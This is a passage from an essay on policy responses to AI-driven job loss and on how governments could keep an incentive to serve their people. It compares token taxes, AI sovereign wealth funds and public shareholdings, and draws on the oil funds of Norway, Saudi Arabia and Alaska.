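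Drago and Laine accept that assisting people with AI isn't an "infinitely durable fix". They want to gain years for people to acquire assets and governments to pass laws. In 2025 they estimated that, on the trend at the time, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time. But by their own argument about competition, if agents are more productive than assistive tools, a country that favours the tools will fall behind, just as they expect a country with a generous welfare state to do.

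They also suggest that states would keep investing in people even if only a few remained useful, to find those few. Suppose one pupil in 1,000 will eventually pay 200 million in tax, and schooling all 1,000 costs 100 million. If the state can't tell who that pupil will be, it gains by schooling everyone. But if a cheap test at age ten can narrow the search to 50 children, the state can save 95 million by not schooling the other 950.

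The democratic part of the programme includes campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures that can keep up with a government using AI. AI could also help citizens track which companies lobbied for a bill. Drago and Laine don't think such reforms would be stable on their own, because the financial incentive to neglect people would remain. The evidence from pensions and Oman is more encouraging, since governments in those cases kept paying for people they didn't need for revenue.

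### A tax on tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies often charge by the token, and the tax would be a percentage of that charge. At 10%, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe the customer's government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to AI companies above some level of revenue.

The government would have to know how many tokens each company sold. Irwin and colleagues propose making cloud providers check usage against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model. The first two methods don't work reliably yet, because a company can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens and models often produce reasoning that customers never see.

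Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on computation because a more efficient model would need less computation to write the same text. They argue that the computation tax on that text would then fall, while the token tax would stay the same. This is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the price, which would raise less as prices fell. If competition cut the price of a task from $1 to one cent, a 10% tax would raise a tenth of a cent instead of 10 cents, and people would have to use AI 100 times as much to bring in the same revenue.

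They also expect opposition from the United States, which threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. They suggest that groups of countries adopt the tax together. The tax could help governments that lose wage taxes to foreign AI companies, but it wouldn't give them a new reason to educate their citizens. A government that relied on token taxes would be closer to the one Drago and Laine fear than a government that relied on income tax would be.

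### Education and local government

Myerson proposes taxing AI to subsidise education, and is most concerned about places that lose so many jobs that children grow up without seeing adults in work they might do themselves. Suppose a course costs 100 and raises a student's lifetime pay by 60. A subsidy of 50 makes the course worth taking for the student, but it still costs more in total than it adds to pay. The case for the subsidy therefore depends on wanting an educated society for its own sake, and a government that cared only about revenue would have no reason to pay it.

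Myerson expects AI to concentrate power, so he also wants to reinforce the local foundations of political institutions. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (Myerson, 2024), he argues from history that a large state needs officials who put it above their local ties, but also needs local investors who trust it to protect their property. National leaders therefore can't safely ignore local leaders. Elected mayors can also build a reputation and then challenge national leaders, which makes it harder for a small group to keep power.

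Local governments would be a better check on the national government if they raised some of their own money. A mayor who relies on national grants can't easily oppose the government that provides them, and larger grants made corruption worse in Brazilian towns. If AI shrank local tax bases, mayors would depend more on the national government just when Myerson wants them to restrain it.

### Shares in AI companies

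Politicians and AI companies made several proposals for public ownership in 2026. The largest is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. It would use a one-time tax to transfer half the stock of the biggest AI companies to a public fund (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) put the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual sales. Paying out 5% of the fund's estimated $7 trillion each year would give every American just over $1,000 annually.

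The payment would depend on companies having the cash. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports an $850 billion valuation for OpenAI. At that valuation, the company would have to pay its shareholders $42.5 billion a year to provide a 5% return. If it needed that money to train models, the fund would have to sell shares or pay people less. Sanders says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses if their value fell. But the public would lose too, because the fund would own half the stock, even though the public had paid nothing for it.

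OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly floated a much smaller transfer, in which leading AI companies would give 5% of their equity to a US fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). On Sanders' valuation, that stake would be worth $700 billion and pay each American about $100 a year. OpenAI had already suggested a public wealth fund in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explained that the fund would include citizens with no investments of their own.

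President Trump also planned to talk to AI companies about public stakes. His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan reported that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in AI companies. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund (Byrne 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*).

In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that AI companies may want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. If a safety rule cut the companies' value by $100 billion, a fund with 5% of the shares would lose $5 billion, and one with half would lose $50 billion. That loss could give the government a reason to oppose the rule, and voters who received dividends might oppose it too.

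Control of the fund matters as much as its size. The president would nominate the seven members of Sanders' commission from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use the fund's votes to block company decisions it thought harmful. A president who managed to fill it with loyalists would gain great influence over the companies and the public's dividends. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy after governments took control of the income, so a state-run AI fund could make the comparison between AI and oil more accurate.

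Individual shareholdings would avoid some of that risk. The US government is already trying a small version, putting $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Growiec and colleagues warn that a scheme meant to keep ownership equal must prevent people from selling or accumulating shares. Russia gave its citizens tradable privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many poor people soon sold theirs cheaply. But people who can't sell their shares must trust the government to keep recognising their claim to them.

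### Which remedies would outlast wages

Growiec and colleagues compare how these policies would affect inequality in the long run, both when some essential work still needs people and when AI can do all of it. For every policy except public shareholdings, they assume the government shares out the money equally.

| Policy | Some work still needs people | AI can do all essential work |
|---|---|---|
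| Shares for everyone | Makes wealth and income more equal | Same |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Makes income more equal | Same |
| Sale of permits to build computers and robots | Makes income more equal | Same |
| Tax on land or energy | Weaker effect | Weaker effect |
| Tax on consumption | Weaker effect | Weaker effect, and may fail if AI systems use much of the output |
| Token tax | Helps at first, then fades | Helps at first, then fades |

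Most of these remedies would still work if people earned no wages, because they take money from the owners of capital. The policies meant to keep people productive do depend on wages. Retraining and assistive tools need employers who will pay for the result, and a 20% wage subsidy is worth little to someone who earns almost nothing.

Revenue from the token tax fades for a different reason. In the model, AI software becomes so plentiful that it earns a shrinking share of income, while computers and robots stay scarce. But Growiec and colleagues leave market power out of the model. If a few companies could keep charging high prices for the best software, a token tax would raise money for longer.

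Basic income also has a political weakness, according to the survey. If the economy grows by 7% a year, a fixed payment of $1,000 loses half its value relative to average income in about ten years. The government could link the payment to capital income, but Growiec and colleagues expect the capital owners who pay for it to lobby for slower increases. Shares, by contrast, would rise in value with the economy without anyone having to vote for an increase.

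### Norway's fund

Supporters of public funds cite Norway most often. Long before companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, Norway had parliamentary government (from 1884), votes for all men (from 1898) and for women (from 1913), and near-universal schooling. It had also regulated another natural resource, hydropower, through early twentieth-century laws under which private plants would eventually return to the state. *Avoiding the resource curse?*, a chapter on Norway's resource policy since 1900, describes this tradition as a firm but pragmatic resource nationalism.

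Norway's parliament created the oil fund in 1990, and the government made its first deposit in 1996. The fund invests only abroad, which limits politicians' ability to favour companies at home. According to VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, the central bank runs the fund for the finance ministry, an arrangement that keeps politicians at a distance. At the end of 2025, the fund held about 21 trillion kroner ($2.1 trillion), or more than $350,000 per Norwegian.

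Since 2001, Norwegian governments have aimed to spend only the oil fund's expected real return. They estimated this at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017, well below what the fund has earned, as Grytten and Hunnes (2021) note in *Ethics, resource rent, environment and petroleum policy*. At the fund's present size, 3% is about 110,000 kroner per person. The limit is a political guideline that a majority in parliament could drop, but governments of both left and right have kept it. Oil companies pay 78% tax on their profits.

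Other countries may be unable to copy Norway's approach, because Norway began with a working democracy, an educated population and companies that knew how to operate at sea. The economist Paul Stevens, speaking at an event reported by Norad, Norway's aid agency, said a country would have to "start with 4,5 million Norwegians". Copying Norway's organisation chart would not be enough to get the same results. *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* studied ten oil producers and found that separating the state oil company, the ministry and the regulator worked where institutions were capable and political competition was strong.

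Rich democracies facing AI already have most of Norway's advantages, so this doubt applies less to them than to poor countries with new oil. The bigger difference is that Norway's fund adds to the taxes it still collects from a well-paid workforce, and AI might remove that revenue. *Avoiding the resource curse?* concludes that it is hard to tell whether even Norway has escaped the curse, because it still relies on oil and gas.

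AI shares would also be a riskier investment. Norway turns income from one industry into shares in thousands of companies around the world, while Sanders' fund would start with shares in the industry it was meant to insure people against. In the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) similarly objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind most such funds. The fund could sell some AI shares and buy shares in other industries, but it would then lose some of its influence over AI.

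### Saudi Arabia's attempt to need its people more

Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 plan is a partial test of whether a government that expects to lose its rents will invest in people's work. The plan followed the 2014 collapse in oil prices. The government opened more jobs to women, whose participation in the workforce rose from under 20% in 2016 to around 35% by 2024. It introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled the rate to 15% in 2020. The share of revenue from sources other than oil rose from about a quarter in 2015 to 40% in 2024.

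This supports Drago and Laine's claim that financial need affects how rulers treat people, but it also shows the limits of relying on that need. Saudis got more jobs and paid more tax but still can't elect a national legislature. Shortly before the state lifted its ban on women driving in 2018, it arrested several women who had campaigned for the right to drive. The crown prince also chairs the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, which has more than $900 billion in assets, so a wealth fund can strengthen a ruler instead of the public.

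### Adopting a remedy in time

Nearly all these remedies need a government willing to adopt them. Irwin and colleagues argue that governments must pass a token tax before they lose their incentive to do so. But while people still have the most power, most also have jobs and may see no urgent need for a new tax. An expensive campaign may also erode the support that a proposal has in polls. Tilo (2026) reports in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* that most Americans liked the idea of AI companies handing over half their stock. A few months later, in November 2026, California's voters rejected a tax on billionaires.

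A government could also repeal the remedy later. Drago and Laine suggest constitutional requirements to meet people's basic needs, which would be harder to repeal than an ordinary law. But courts would still have to enforce them against a government that controlled the money and, after AGI, perhaps an automated police force.

One reply is that people who receive a payment will organise to defend it, as pensioners have for decades. A payment to everyone would have even more defenders, and they would be hard to portray as a minority living at others' expense. Alaska's yearly payment to its residents has been a test of this for more than forty years.

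### What happened to Alaska's dividend

In 1976, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of similar states and found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have worked less, while others may have found jobs because Alaskans had more to spend. Researchers at the University of Alaska estimated that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year out of poverty, in a state of about 740,000. These results are encouraging, but the dividend is too small to test how people would respond to a payment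 they could live on.

Alaskans at first defended the dividend they receive from the state's Permanent Fund. In 1999, the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and about 83% said no. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022 to help close a large deficit. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Legislators now decide the amount each year.

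Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising to restore the full dividend. In 2019 he vetoed about $130 million of the state university's funding while seeking a dividend of around $3,000. After protests and a recall campaign, he agreed to smaller cuts over three years, and the legislature approved a dividend of $1,606. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000; under the old formula it would have been well over $3,000. That year, legislators overrode the governor's vetoes to increase school funding.

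The lobby for Alaska's dividend kept it alive but couldn't protect its value. People who wanted larger cheques were competing for money with those who wanted better schools, partly because Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and voters have been reluctant to bring it back. A dividend could therefore leave people with some income while weakening the public services that Drago and Laine worry about. Legislators were short of money when they cut the dividend, and they spent much of the savings on services for the same people, so the cuts don't show a government abandoning people it no longer needs.

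Alaska's constitution protected the fund itself more effectively, and the fund now holds more than $80 billion. New Mexico went further and tied money from its oil-rich permanent fund to education. In 2022, about 70% of voters approved a constitutional amendment to withdraw more each year, mainly for young children. The legislature can't redirect that money without voters' approval. A constitution can force a government to spend money on schools, but officials still have to care whether children learn, and New Mexico's pupils still score at or near the bottom of national tests, partly because so many of them are poor.
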